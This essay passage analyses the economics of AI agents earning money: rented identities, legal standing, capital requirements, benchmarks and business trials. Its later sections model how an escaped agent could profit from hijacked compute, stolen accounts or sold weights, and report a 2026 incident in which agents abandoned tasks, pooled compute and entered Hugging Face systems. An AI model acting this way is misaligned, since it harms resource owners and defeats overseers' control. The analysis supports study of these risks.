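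Rented delivery-app accounts and money mules show two other ways of charging for an account, by weekly rent and by commission. A courier without papers who rents an account has to cover the rent from the hours one person can ride, while eight copies of an agent could spread the same rent over 1,344 hours a week. A money mule, who lets other people pass money through a personal bank account, takes a percentage of the amount, as a platform does. That percentage doesn't fall when more copies share the account. A 5% commission would raise the price an agent needs from $2.95 to $3.11.

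A programmer can give up 5% of their salary and still gain, because the salary is far above the cost of food and rent and nobody can copy the programmer to compete it away. An AI agent can be copied, so in a competitive market it has nothing left over from which to pay even 1%.

### Would legal standing give agents a surplus?

If the law let every agent own property and make contracts, the identity fee would disappear and buyers could sue a careless agent. The agent in the claims example would stop losing 35 cents an hour, but it would only break even because its competitors would still sell at cost. The self-owning machines in Hanson's model also only broke even.

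The argument that AI rights would make humans safer is weaker if lawful work pays an agent only enough to cover the compute it uses, because wages then give the agent very little reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, as Cowen and Pearson summarize it, Salib and Goldstein argue that an agent with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them would do best to disempower or destroy humans. Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), arguing that property and contract rights would let humans and AIs trade peacefully. Rights would still protect anything an agent obtained in another way, such as a gift or the profit from a discovery, and an agent that expected to own something later might value that protection now.

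Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company run by AIs and owned by humans. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Every action would need a secure digital certificate. The human owner would first give one to an AI manager, which could then pass limited powers on to other AIs. Buyers would know whom to sue, and courts could trace each action to a human owner, who would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

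A-corps would remove much of the contract discount, but the surplus would still go to their human owners as profit. The AIs would gain control over resources they need for their goals. Arbel and colleagues think this would encourage AIs to share an A-corp only with others that have the same goals, making each A-corp a stable unit that responds to fines. They also think the law would have to require A-corps, because voluntary adoption would not be enough.

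In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that comes closer to self-ownership. It would create a "non-human corporation" that is run by AI agents or robots, needs no shareholders and could keep its own profits. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous form would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. These people would be lending their identity lawfully and would presumably charge for the risk, as other lenders do.

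The Senate took the bill up again in committee in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). It had not become law by late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that it would make Argentina a laboratory of impunity. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. President Javier Milei replied that an agent that values its survival or resources would fear bankruptcy and confiscation. But an agent that earns only the cost of its compute has nothing to confiscate.

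### Making agents post capital

As a thought experiment rather than a recommendation, Cowen and Pearson ask whether "untethered" agents should have to hold capital, as banks do, so that they have something to lose. An agent is untethered if nobody can trace its actions to a legally accountable person or organization. For the requirement to work, an agent would need a lasting identity, a reason to value money, and assets that courts could seize.

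If an agent had to post $50,000 in capital and could borrow it at 10% interest, it would pay $5,000 a year, or about seven cents an hour for each of eight copies running continuously. Insurance could be cheaper, because the insurer holds one pool of capital for many customers. Cowen and Pearson compare this to car insurance, which lets people drive without having the cash to pay for a five-car pileup.

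An agent without assets would have trouble registering for a legal identity. Cowen and Pearson acknowledge the paradox that it must already have made money outside the system to pay for registration, unless someone lends it the money. A lender or insurer would want to know the agent's history, but an agent might be able to escape that history by abandoning its legal identity after a loss. It could also spread its business over many identities, so that a fine on one would barely hurt it. Lenders who cannot tell a reliable agent from one that plans to disappear will charge both for the risk.

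If the agent can borrow at 10%, whether it gains by registering depends on its customers. In the claims example, registration costs seven cents an hour but saves the agent a five-cent identity fee and 30 cents lost to customers' distrust, so it should register for financial reasons alone. An agent that sells programs to buyers who test them first saves only the five cents, so it would earn more by staying unregistered.

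### Banks and compute providers as checkpoints

Nobody can order an untethered agent to register, so Cowen and Pearson would put the obligation on those who deal with it. Compute providers, payment companies and other firms could be liable for serving an unregistered agent. Cowen and Pearson borrow an analogy from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center: such an agent is like a ship without a flag, which any port may turn away.

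Denton argues for controlling agents through banks and payment networks in particular. Payments are easy to count, a few large networks carry most of them, and those networks already have a legal duty to block money launderers. He suggests that agents' wallets could require registration and have spending limits, and that cutting off access to payments could serve as an off-switch. If fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated, regulators could relax the limits.

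In the fee model, a checkpoint raises q, the chance of a penalty. If banks caught half of all lenders each year instead of 5%, the expected penalty would rise to $25,000 and the fee for eight copies to about 37 cents an agent-hour. The added risk makes lending expensive even for lenders who are never caught. But detection is poor today in comparable cases. Cowen and Pearson cite a 2011 United Nations report that found authorities seize less than 1% of laundered criminal proceeds.

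Agents could avoid the checkpoints by using private hardware, stolen credentials or providers that ignore the rules. Cowen and Pearson concede that their scheme would therefore mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". In an August 2026 response to their essay, Broughel agrees that the burden of compliance falls only on those who comply. He regards this as a normal limit of regulation. Banks have to identify their customers even though some use false names, and a rule is worth having if it improves behavior at the margin.

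His defense is reasonable as far as deterrence goes, but registration can also raise the price of an agent-hour. If it costs lawful agents seven cents an hour, competition adds seven cents to the market price, and an unregistered agent that sells work its buyers can test receives the higher price too. With an identity fee of five cents, that agent would go from losing five cents an hour to earning two. To avoid subsidizing evasion, regulators would have to make working outside the system cost more than registering, for instance by getting most compute providers to turn unregistered agents away.

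Compute is a promising place to do this while a few large companies own most rentable compute. An agent that only small or foreign providers will serve has to pay whatever they charge. A 10% markup on the usual $2.95 would add about 30 cents to the cost of an agent-hour, six times the identity fee in the example. Owners of compute would collect this surcharge, and part of it would be economic rent created by the rule.

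Broughel also suggests a small tax on each transaction an agent makes, which compute providers and payment companies would collect. A one-cent tax would hardly matter on an hour of claims work sold for $2.95. But Ant's system lets agents pay each other as little as $0.000001, and one cent is 10,000 times that. The tax would discourage abuse that depends on huge numbers of transactions, along with any honest trade between agents that depends on tiny payments.

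## Can an agent that starts with nothing earn enough to become an owner?

An AI agent that owned even one processor would collect the same rent as any other owner. To buy one, it has to earn more than it spends until it has saved the price, or borrow the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels between an ordinary tool and an agent that supports itself. At the first, a person supplies the accounts and compute and can shut the agent down by withdrawing them. At the second, the agent holds its own money and covers its own costs. At the third, it can start copies of itself with other hosting companies, and at the fourth, it can revise its own methods as markets change. The last two levels depend on the second, because copies that cannot pay for compute soon stop.

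### The break-even condition

An agent reaches the second level when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over a day or a week. The costs are C_inf for running the model, C_tool for outside software, C_cloud for servers and storage, C_tx for transaction fees, and C_retry for work that fails and has to be repeated.

For a single agent-hour, the condition is m ≥ 0, with two adjustments. The cost of compute, k · r_c, has to include tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. The condition also has to include the identity fee, f, because Qu and colleagues assume that the agent deals in cryptocurrency and list no cost for borrowing a name.

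Failed attempts raise the agent's cost per hour sold. If compute costs $2.00 an hour and buyers accept only 80% of the agent's work, each hour it sells takes 1.25 hours of compute and costs $2.50.

Breaking even on average does not keep an agent running, either. If an agent gains or loses $100 each week with equal odds, losses will eventually use up any reserve it has. If it gains in 62.5% of weeks instead, it makes $25 a week on average, and the chance that it ever goes broke is 22% with a reserve of $300 and 0.6% with a reserve of $1,000. An agent that starts with nothing is most likely to fail early, before it has built a reserve.

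### What 15 cents an hour can do

Suppose compute costs $2.00 an agent-hour, buyers pay $2.20 without any contract discount, and the identity fee is $0.05. The margin is $0.15. A copy that works around the clock needs $336 to pay for a week of compute in advance, and it earns $25.20 in that week. If the agent spends all its earnings on more copies, its fleet grows by

weekly growth = m / (T · k · r_c)

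where T is the number of weeks of compute that it has to pay for before its customers pay. With T = 1, growth is 0.15 / 2.00, or 7.5% a week, which multiplies the fleet about 43 times in a year. If customers take four weeks to pay, growth drops to 1.9% a week and the fleet grows only 2.6-fold.

Small changes in price have very large effects. The table shows what happens to a fleet of 100 copies when T = 1 and nothing limits its growth.

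| Price of an agent-hour | Margin | Weekly growth | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | −$0.05 | −2.5% | 27 |
| $2.05 | $0.00 | 0% | 100 |
| $2.10 | $0.05 | 2.5% | 360 |
| $2.20 | $0.15 | 7.5% | 4,300 |
| $2.50 | $0.45 | 22.5% | 3.8 million |

At a price of $2.20 an hour, a 7% contract discount is enough to eliminate the margin. Upwork's 10% commission, or 22 cents, would also eliminate it.

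No fleet can grow like this for long, because its own supply eventually lowers the price. Suppose 10,000 agents already do this kind of work and buyers spend a fixed total on it. Adding 732 copies would lower the price from $2.20 to $2.05 and eliminate the margin. An agent that started with one copy would take about 21 months to reach that number, or somewhat longer because its margin shrinks as it grows. By then its working capital would be about $246,000, up from $336, and it would keep that capital after the margin disappeared.

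Rivals are likely to end the growth much sooner. A company with $10 million that noticed the profit could immediately pay for a week of compute for almost 30,000 copies. Even if the company took ten weeks to notice, the agent would only have doubled its money by then. So an agent may become an owner if its margin lasts long enough, even if the margin isn't permanent.

If a used processor cost $20,000, a single copy that saved $25.20 a week would need 15 years to buy it. The 43 copies the agent could have after a year of reinvestment would together save about $1,080 a week and could buy one in four or five months. The agent could then rent out the processor at $2.00 an hour and bring in up to $17,520 a year before the cost of power, even if its own work earned nothing.

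### Where would the first $336 come from?

Hanson's uploads start by borrowing. An agent with a margin of $0.15 could do the same, even at a high interest rate, since 2% a week on $336 is $6.72 and its weekly profit is $25.20. At a margin of zero, it could not pay any interest. But if the weights were freely available, a lender who believed in the margin would do better to rent the processor, run the same weights and keep the whole $25.20, without relying on a borrower that no court recognizes.

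The money could also come from the person who launches the agent. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps what it earns, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays the developer part of its surplus. They expect the last two, which benefit the developer, to appear first. If the agent handed over half its profit from the start, its fleet would grow 3.75% a week, or about sevenfold in a year instead of 43-fold.

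Some agents have received money because they were famous. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", according to a 2025 BBC headline that Qu and colleagues cite. Most agents of this kind rely on meme coins, digital tokens whose value comes mainly from publicity. Truth Terminal is a poor model for other agents because publicity, unlike labor, is scarce, and a thousand copies of it would not each attract the same attention. Qu and colleagues also regard such income as fragile, because it comes from a single source and a platform can change its rules.

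### Which lawful work could leave a margin?

Qu and colleagues point out that an agent does not have to be profitable at every task or all the time. It can work in one narrow field, or only when prices are high, and stop renting compute the rest of the time. Its competitors can do this too, so a narrow field helps only if something keeps them out.

Some markets may be too small for companies. If a kind of work yields $25 a week in profit, a company that pays a manager $20 an hour loses money once the manager spends more than 75 minutes a week on it. An agent that needs no manager can earn the $25. But it cannot grow much in such a small market, so it has to keep finding new ones, and it is protected from competition only until companies let their own agents look for small markets unsupervised.

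A better method can also produce a margin. Suppose the price and everyone else's costs are both $2.00. An agent that does the work with 10% less compute spends $1.80, pays its 5-cent identity fee and keeps 15 cents. If it can hide the method while delivering the result, the margin may last for some time. Rivals with the same weights are well placed to find the same method, especially if they have more compute to search with.

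Work that buyers can test before they pay suits an agent best, because it carries little or no contract discount. Programming often fits, and Qu and colleagues expect independent agents to displace freelancers there first, at the entry and middle levels. But new sellers can also enter this kind of work easily, so an agent can avoid distrust and still face the hardest competition on price. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking revenue may therefore turn to illicit work if it pays more.

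### How much freelance work can agents do?

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans, advertisements and data analysis, to a standard a paying client would accept. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The data company Scale, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median value at $200 and the median time for a human professional at about 11.5 hours.

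Human evaluators compare each result with the work of the professional who was paid for the job. In October 2025, when the index appeared, they judged the best agent's work at least as good on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

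These scores measure ability, but an agent also has to pay for its failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 on a project and Fable 5 up to $150. If clients paid the same price they would pay a human for each success and nothing for a failure, an average attempt would bring in the following amounts.

| Model | Success rate | Revenue per attempt at $200 | Revenue per attempt at $600 | Most it could spend |
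|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $13 | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $17 | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $95 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $83 | $248 | $150 (assumed) |

The last column is a cost limit, and many projects cost less. But an agent that spent $150 on every attempt would need to succeed 25% of the time to break even on $600 projects and 75% of the time on $200 projects. Fable 5 was below both rates, but Fable 5.2 is above 25%, so it could make money on the $600 projects if its costs were similar and clients kept paying human prices. Clients would have little reason to pay those prices once many sellers offered the same model.

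An agent could improve these figures by choosing its projects well. Success rates on the index do not fall for projects that take humans longer, so an agent might do best to pursue large, well-paid commissions. But agents are less good at recognizing which results a client will accept. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent judge the projects, it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's results, while human evaluators passed 8.3%. It passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's results as the humans did. An agent that sold work with such poor judgment would deliver much that clients refuse to pay for and damage its reputation.

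The spending limits also suggest that an agent-hour can cost much more than the $2.95 rent for one H100. If Fable 5 used its whole budget on a project that takes a person 11.5 hours, it would cost $13 for each human hour replaced. Part of that is the developer's markup, which an agent running its own weights would not pay. Other agents are much cheaper. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, an earlier and less capable model.

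Other tests of ability gave less favorable results than the 41.3%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the organization's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Price is a separate obstacle. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, which costs $40 per million output tokens.

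### What have agents earned in business?

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses. Three leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five online businesses on November 30, 2026. Andon Labs gave every business $1,000, an American bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, all of which an agent that starts with nothing lacks. The agents had to come up with the products themselves and could not get human help. They had to deliver within 24 hours, refund customers easily and avoid unsolicited sales messages.

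All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, but it made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business, $65 of which went to advertising. A business selling funeral programs made two sales and lost $503, while one called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. Eight of the businesses together made 11 sales and lost $1,142, or about $104 per sale.

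Seventy-seven hours is a very short trial, since many businesses that later succeed lose money in their first three days. Andon Labs has also run a shop for longer. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes how the shop's owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff, made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *When an AI agent opens a new store* put the shop's revenue that spring at only $2,000. A visitor in September found no customers, and the shop was "losing money fast", according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

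A café in Stockholm run by an AI agent allows a more direct comparison of revenue with the cost of the model. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, before any payment for coffee, rent or staff. If nine customers spent $7 each, revenue would be $63 a day, or about $2.60 an hour averaged over 24 hours. Even if the coffee were free, that would not cover the compute of an agent that cost as much per hour as an H100.

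The best results come from shops that an agent ran in its developer's offices. In the first phase of the experiment, the agent, Claudius, lost money and sold tungsten cubes to Anthropic's employees well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which losing weeks became rare. Requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped a great deal. A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and may have done more harm than good.

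These shops had unusual advantages. Their customers worked in the same building, and people stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Tungsten cubes became much easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. The reported profits also exclude the cost of running the models. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to sell goods for more than it paid when someone else supplies the capital and the customers. An agent that had to pay for both might still have made a loss.

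Qu and colleagues mention one case in which revenue may have exceeded the cost of compute. An agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder's LinkedIn post. If each post had 1,000 words, the agent wrote about 2.7 million tokens, which would cost roughly $107 at Fable 5.2's price and far less with a cheaper model. But nothing stops others who can also produce 2,000 posts a week from competing, and at ten cents a post, the price has little room to fall.

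None of these trials shows an agent paying for its own compute over a long period, and some of the models are already out of date. The Remote Labor Index suggests ability is improving quickly. But the agents in the business trials mostly lacked customers, and a more capable model does not necessarily attract more customers when competitors use it too.

### Are the weights an asset?

An agent that has its own weights may start with a file that companies would pay billions for, because training a leading model is very expensive. Mark Xu developed this argument from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) illustrates it with a hypothetical AI called Alice. A company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars to train Alice, which then copies itself to computers outside Alpha's control.

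Alpha might have between 100 and a million times as much money and equipment as the escaped copy, Alice. Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. The employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which other funds would pay for. Counting that knowledge, the employee might leave with nearly 10% of the fund's value.

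In the same way, Alice could sell its weights to Beta, a company that wants to compete with Alpha. Xu and Shulman estimate their value to Beta from three assumptions:

- A monopoly on Alice's work is worth one to three times what it cost to train Alice, or $1–3 trillion.
- Competition between Alpha and Beta cuts the available profits by only half.
- Beta captures 10–50% of the market.

They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. The low figure is $1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1. The high figures give $3 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5, or $750 billion, so the upper limit of $1.5 trillion holds only if one of the two factors of 0.5 does not apply. Even $50 billion would make Alice a large owner, since it would build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at the price Huang gave in 2026.

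The first assumption rests on an argument about investors. If they foresee how valuable such a model will be, they will bid up the price of chips and researchers until training it returns perhaps three times the investment, but not 30 times. A model's training cost is then a rough guide to what it can earn. If investors are less farsighted or cannot raise enough money, the model's training cost may be very different from what it can earn.

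Ben Pace, a commenter on the essay, disputed the second assumption. Two sellers of the same thing can undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of production, so a second seller may eliminate much more than half of the profit. If competition removed 95% of it, the weights would be worth $5–75 billion under the other assumptions, and if it removed all of it, they would be worth nothing to Beta. Xu replied that he was unsure how such markets work in practice and had looked briefly for data without finding any. Real companies with few rivals often keep some profit because they have loyal customers or different products. But Pace's objection is the same as the argument that free entry brings an agent's own pay down to cost, and it becomes stronger with each additional buyer of the weights.

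The agent would find it hard to limit the number of buyers, because it still has the file after selling it and can sell another copy the next day. Beta would pay much more for an exclusive sale, but no court would enforce the agent's promise not to sell again. Beta would therefore offer a lower price, since competitors may later buy the same file.

Beta could also take the weights and not pay. The agent can prove its ability by doing sample work without handing over the file, but eventually one side has to go first. An agent that delivers first cannot sue for the money, and a buyer that pays first may receive a damaged file and have nobody to sue. For a fee, a trusted intermediary could hold the payment until both sides were satisfied. But the weights still belong to the developer unless it has given them away, so a lawful intermediary or buyer would have good reason to refuse.

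### How quickly could an agent catch up?

Xu and Shulman write that the hedge fund's former employee would take 13 years to match the fund, even with twice the fund's yearly growth rate. That is correct if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year, because the fund starts with 10,000 times as much and 13 doublings close a gap of about 8,200 times. This requires extraordinary returns. If the fund grows 5% a year, the employee's wealth has to grow 110%.

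If "twice the growth rate" means 10% a year against 5%, the employee gains only 4.8% on the fund each year, and the time needed is

ln(10,000) / ln(1.10 / 1.05) ≈ 198 years

Another commenter, Hoagy, made the same point but divided by ln(1.05) and got 189 years. Hoagy also noted that an investor can grow much faster by attracting other people's money, as large fund managers have. An agent would struggle to do this without the legal standing to promise investors a share.

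For an agent that sells its labor, the result again depends on its margin. With the 43-fold yearly growth from the earlier example, it would close a 10,000-fold wealth gap with a company growing 5% a year in about two and a half years, if nothing slowed it down. With a margin of zero, the gap would widen. Donald Hobson and Daniel Kokotajlo rejected the comparison of wealth because an agent might gain power through sabotage or theft without earning it.

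### How long do weights keep their value?

The main alternatives to an agent's weights are open-weight models, which anyone can download and which improve over time while the agent's file does not. If one of them does the same work at the same cost, nobody has a reason to pay for the agent's file. If the best open-weight model is worse, the agent's weights are worth at most what a user saves by running them instead of that model.

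That saving can disappear quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

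Suppose the agent holds the better model from the earlier example, which does a job on $2.95 of compute when the best free model needs $8.85. If the cost of the job on free models also falls 13-fold a year, it reaches $2.95 in about five months, and the agent loses its advantage. At the faster initial rate, this takes three months. The agent could then download the newer free model and work with that, but its own weights would have no market value.

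The cost of paid work may fall more slowly than these test results suggest. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that completing a job also takes retries, checking and often a person's approval, and the cost of these may not fall as fast. Another asked how much of the decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium when they reach a new level of performance, so part of the early fall could be the loss of that premium. If so, whoever controls a model's weights earns the most from them in the first few months.

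Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because those developers also keep making a given level of performance cheaper. The argument is a good one for developers that release a new model every few months, but falling prices hurt an agent with a copy of last spring's model, because it faces cheaper competition from both free models and the developer that trained its model.

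For a few months, an agent with the only other copy of a leading model could still make large profits. If it sold each job for just under $8.85 and spent $2.95 on compute, its profit in the first week would be about twice what it spent. By reinvesting everything, it could grow from one copy to about 1,600 in eight weeks, even as the free model became cheaper, provided it found enough customers, gave no discounts and paid no fees. But the developer has the same weights and can lower its licence fee at any time. If the two undercut each other, as Pace expects, the price falls to $2.95 and the agent's margin disappears. The developer may keep its fee high while the agent has few customers, but each copy the agent adds gives the developer more reason to cut the fee.

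## Does hijacking compute, accounts or money change the outcome?

An AI agent that settles insurance claims on a rented H100 takes in $2.95 an hour and pays all of it to the processor's owner. If the agent hijacks the H100, it keeps the $2.95, but it could make the same amount by renting the processor out instead of settling claims. The money it keeps is therefore the owner's rental income, k · r_c, and its labor still earns nothing.

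Human thieves already collect income from hijacked compute without any AI labor. In cryptojacking, hackers use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) treat this as a precedent for misaligned agents, which pursue goals nobody intended and might use hijacked compute to run more agents.

Hijacking a busy processor doesn't change the price of an agent-hour either. One agent replaces another, so the supply of agent-hours stays the same. The price falls only if the processor would otherwise have been idle.

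### What is worth stealing?

If the surplus from AI work goes to the owners of scarce assets, a thief gains most by stealing those assets. The claims example gives a rough ranking.

| Hijacked asset | Gain to the agent |
|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can download | Nothing |
| A trusted company's name and account | $0.65 per agent-hour |
| A seller's place at the top of a platform's list | Up to $1.60 per one-hour job |
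| An H100 | $2.95 per hour |
| $10,000 in cash | The rent of an H100 for about 20 weeks |

The company's name is worth 65 cents to the agent because the agent saves the five-cent identity fee, avoids the 60-cent discount for distrust and leaves the company to pay for mistakes. By Xu and Shulman's estimate, secret weights could be worth billions of dollars, but only while few others can sell them. An agent that takes cash doesn't have to do any work.

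Which asset is most valuable to steal depends on the market. If the world had more compute than work for it, a thief would gain more from an insurer's contract or its claims records than from an H100.

### What would the agent keep?

An agent would lose part of the $2.95 to the costs of theft. If it can sell a share u of the hours for which it holds a processor, and loses a share v of its revenue in laundering the money, its margin per hour is

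m = u · [(1 − v) · (1 − d) · w_A − f]

Suppose the agent holds each processor for five weeks on average. It spends 10% of that time gaining the next one and loses 30% to concealment, so u is 0.6. Buyers who cannot sue the agent pay it $2.65 an hour, laundering takes 10% and the identity fee is five cents. The agent then keeps about $1.40, less than half of what the owner loses.

These inputs are invented. The same agent lost 35 cents an hour when it lawfully rented a processor, but it gains $1.40 an hour by hijacking one, all of which comes from the processor's owner.

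### How large can a stolen stock grow?

Owners find hijacked processors and take them back. If an agent gains G processors a week and loses a fraction δ of its stock, the stock S changes each week by

change in S = G − δ · S

The stock stops growing when losses equal gains, at S = G / δ, where G is the amount gained each week and δ is the fraction of the stock lost. An agent that gains 100 processors and loses 20% of its stock each week has 100 after one week, 180 after two and 446 after ten. It levels off at 500, because 20% of 500 is 100. At $2 per processor-hour, 500 processors are worth $168,000 a week, before subtracting the costs of theft.

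G / δ is also the weekly gain multiplied by the average number of weeks the agent holds a processor. Doubling the weekly gain or halving the loss rate would raise the level to 1,000.

Money may last longer than processors. Allowing for the slow start, an agent that saved the full $168,000 a week would have about $8 million after its first year, enough to buy 400 used processors at $20,000 each. Theft could therefore provide the starting capital that an agent cannot save from lawful work at a zero margin. But courts can confiscate the proceeds of crime, including any processors bought with them.

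The stock can grow without limit only if gains rise with it, and faster than losses do. Suppose each processor helps the agent gain more, so that it gains 25% of its stock each week. If it loses 20% a week, the stock grows 5% a week, and 100 processors become about 1,260 in a year. If it gains only 15% a week, the 100 processors shrink to about seven.

Even growth of 5% a week would eventually run into limits. If the agent can reach only 10,000 processors, and its gains shrink in proportion to the share it already holds, its holdings level off at 2,000. A large fleet is also easier to notice. If that were the only limit, and the loss rate rose by one percentage point for every 1,000 processors, growth would stop at 5,000.

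### When more agents make theft easier

Crawley and Tanaka's model, published in October 2026, describes agents that get better at gaining resources as their number grows. It measures the population in active AI systems instead of processors. The population can grow by starting a system on hijacked compute or by recruiting one already running elsewhere.

If N agents work independently, the population changes according to

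τ · dN/dt = N · (κ · q − μ)

Here τ is the time one attempt takes, q is the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in that time. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, the population grows only if more than one attempt in five succeeds. If the chance of success is 10%, a population of a thousand agents shrinks at the same rate as a population of ten.

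If all N agents collaborate on one attempt, a single chance of success, p(N), replaces q. A success then adds κ agents for every existing one. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) · (N / N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the chance of success in a group of N_ref agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, 16 agents have a 10% chance of success and β is 0.035. Doubling the group to 32 reduces the chance of failure only from 90% to about 87.8%. But the population needs a 20% chance to break even, and it reaches that at

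N_crit = N_ref · [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β) = 16 · (0.9 / 0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A population of 400 would die out and one of 500 would grow, even though the agents are equally capable in both. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect. A developer who tests 16 agents and sees no growth has therefore not shown that 1,000 are safe.

The number 463 is only an illustration, and it is very sensitive to the inputs. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the first four rows below. The other rows use their formula with different values of β and μ.

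| Case | Population needed for growth |
|---|---|
| Original example | 463 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the population | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off because of a bottleneck | 550 |
| Crowding makes large groups less effective | 761, and growth stops at 2,610 |
| β = 0.025 | about 1,780 |
| β = 0.069 | about 88 |
| Losses a quarter higher | about 2,900 |
| Losses twice as high | about 1.7 million |

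Higher losses have such a large effect because each doubling of the population adds so little to its chance of success. If the model is right, owners who found and shut down hijacked systems twice as fast would therefore cut the danger by much more than half.

The model rests on several assumptions:

- The population loses the same fraction of its agents in each period, whatever its size.
- Compute, stolen access and systems to recruit never become scarce.
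- A success adds agents in proportion to the size of the population.
- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- Agents can share their discoveries well enough for useful work to grow with their number.
- A success adds more agents than the population loses in the same period.

The assumptions of a constant loss rate and an unlimited supply are the hardest to accept. If 463 agents each ran on a hijacked H100, the owners would lose about $229,000 a week. With 46,300 agents, they would lose $23 million a week and would probably search much harder. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that both the loss rate and the supply may depend on the size of the population. If so, a population that passes the threshold may stop growing at a larger size, as it does in the case with crowding.

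Evidence for the value of β is limited. OpenAI published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a software security test, and Crawley and Tanaka's fits to them give values between 0.025 and 0.069. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test does not measure whether agents can increase their own numbers. Over that range of β, the threshold in the example varies twentyfold.

Crawley and Tanaka do not know whether any existing population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, far more than the 16 in its published security results. They also cite research in which language models set up copies of themselves on other computers. They want developers to increase populations gradually in controlled settings and re-estimate the threshold for each new model.

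### What has happened so far

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI diverted compute from the company that owned it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately on security tests pooled their work and computing power, and in July entered Hugging Face's systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR and found that about 1,200 agents were involved from July 7 to 13 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

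Some agents abandoned their assigned tasks and gathered access and information for the group, while others declined to take part. The activity did not improve their test scores. The agents ran on OpenAI's compute throughout, so OpenAI paid for work it had not ordered.

If each of the 1,200 agents had used one H100 for the whole week, renting the H100s at $2.95 an hour each would have cost about $595,000. The true cost could be much higher, because the agents used unusually large amounts of compute, or much lower, because they spent part of it on their assigned work. In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, the group grew by recruiting agents that were already running, and each recruit brought its own compute, which OpenAI paid for.

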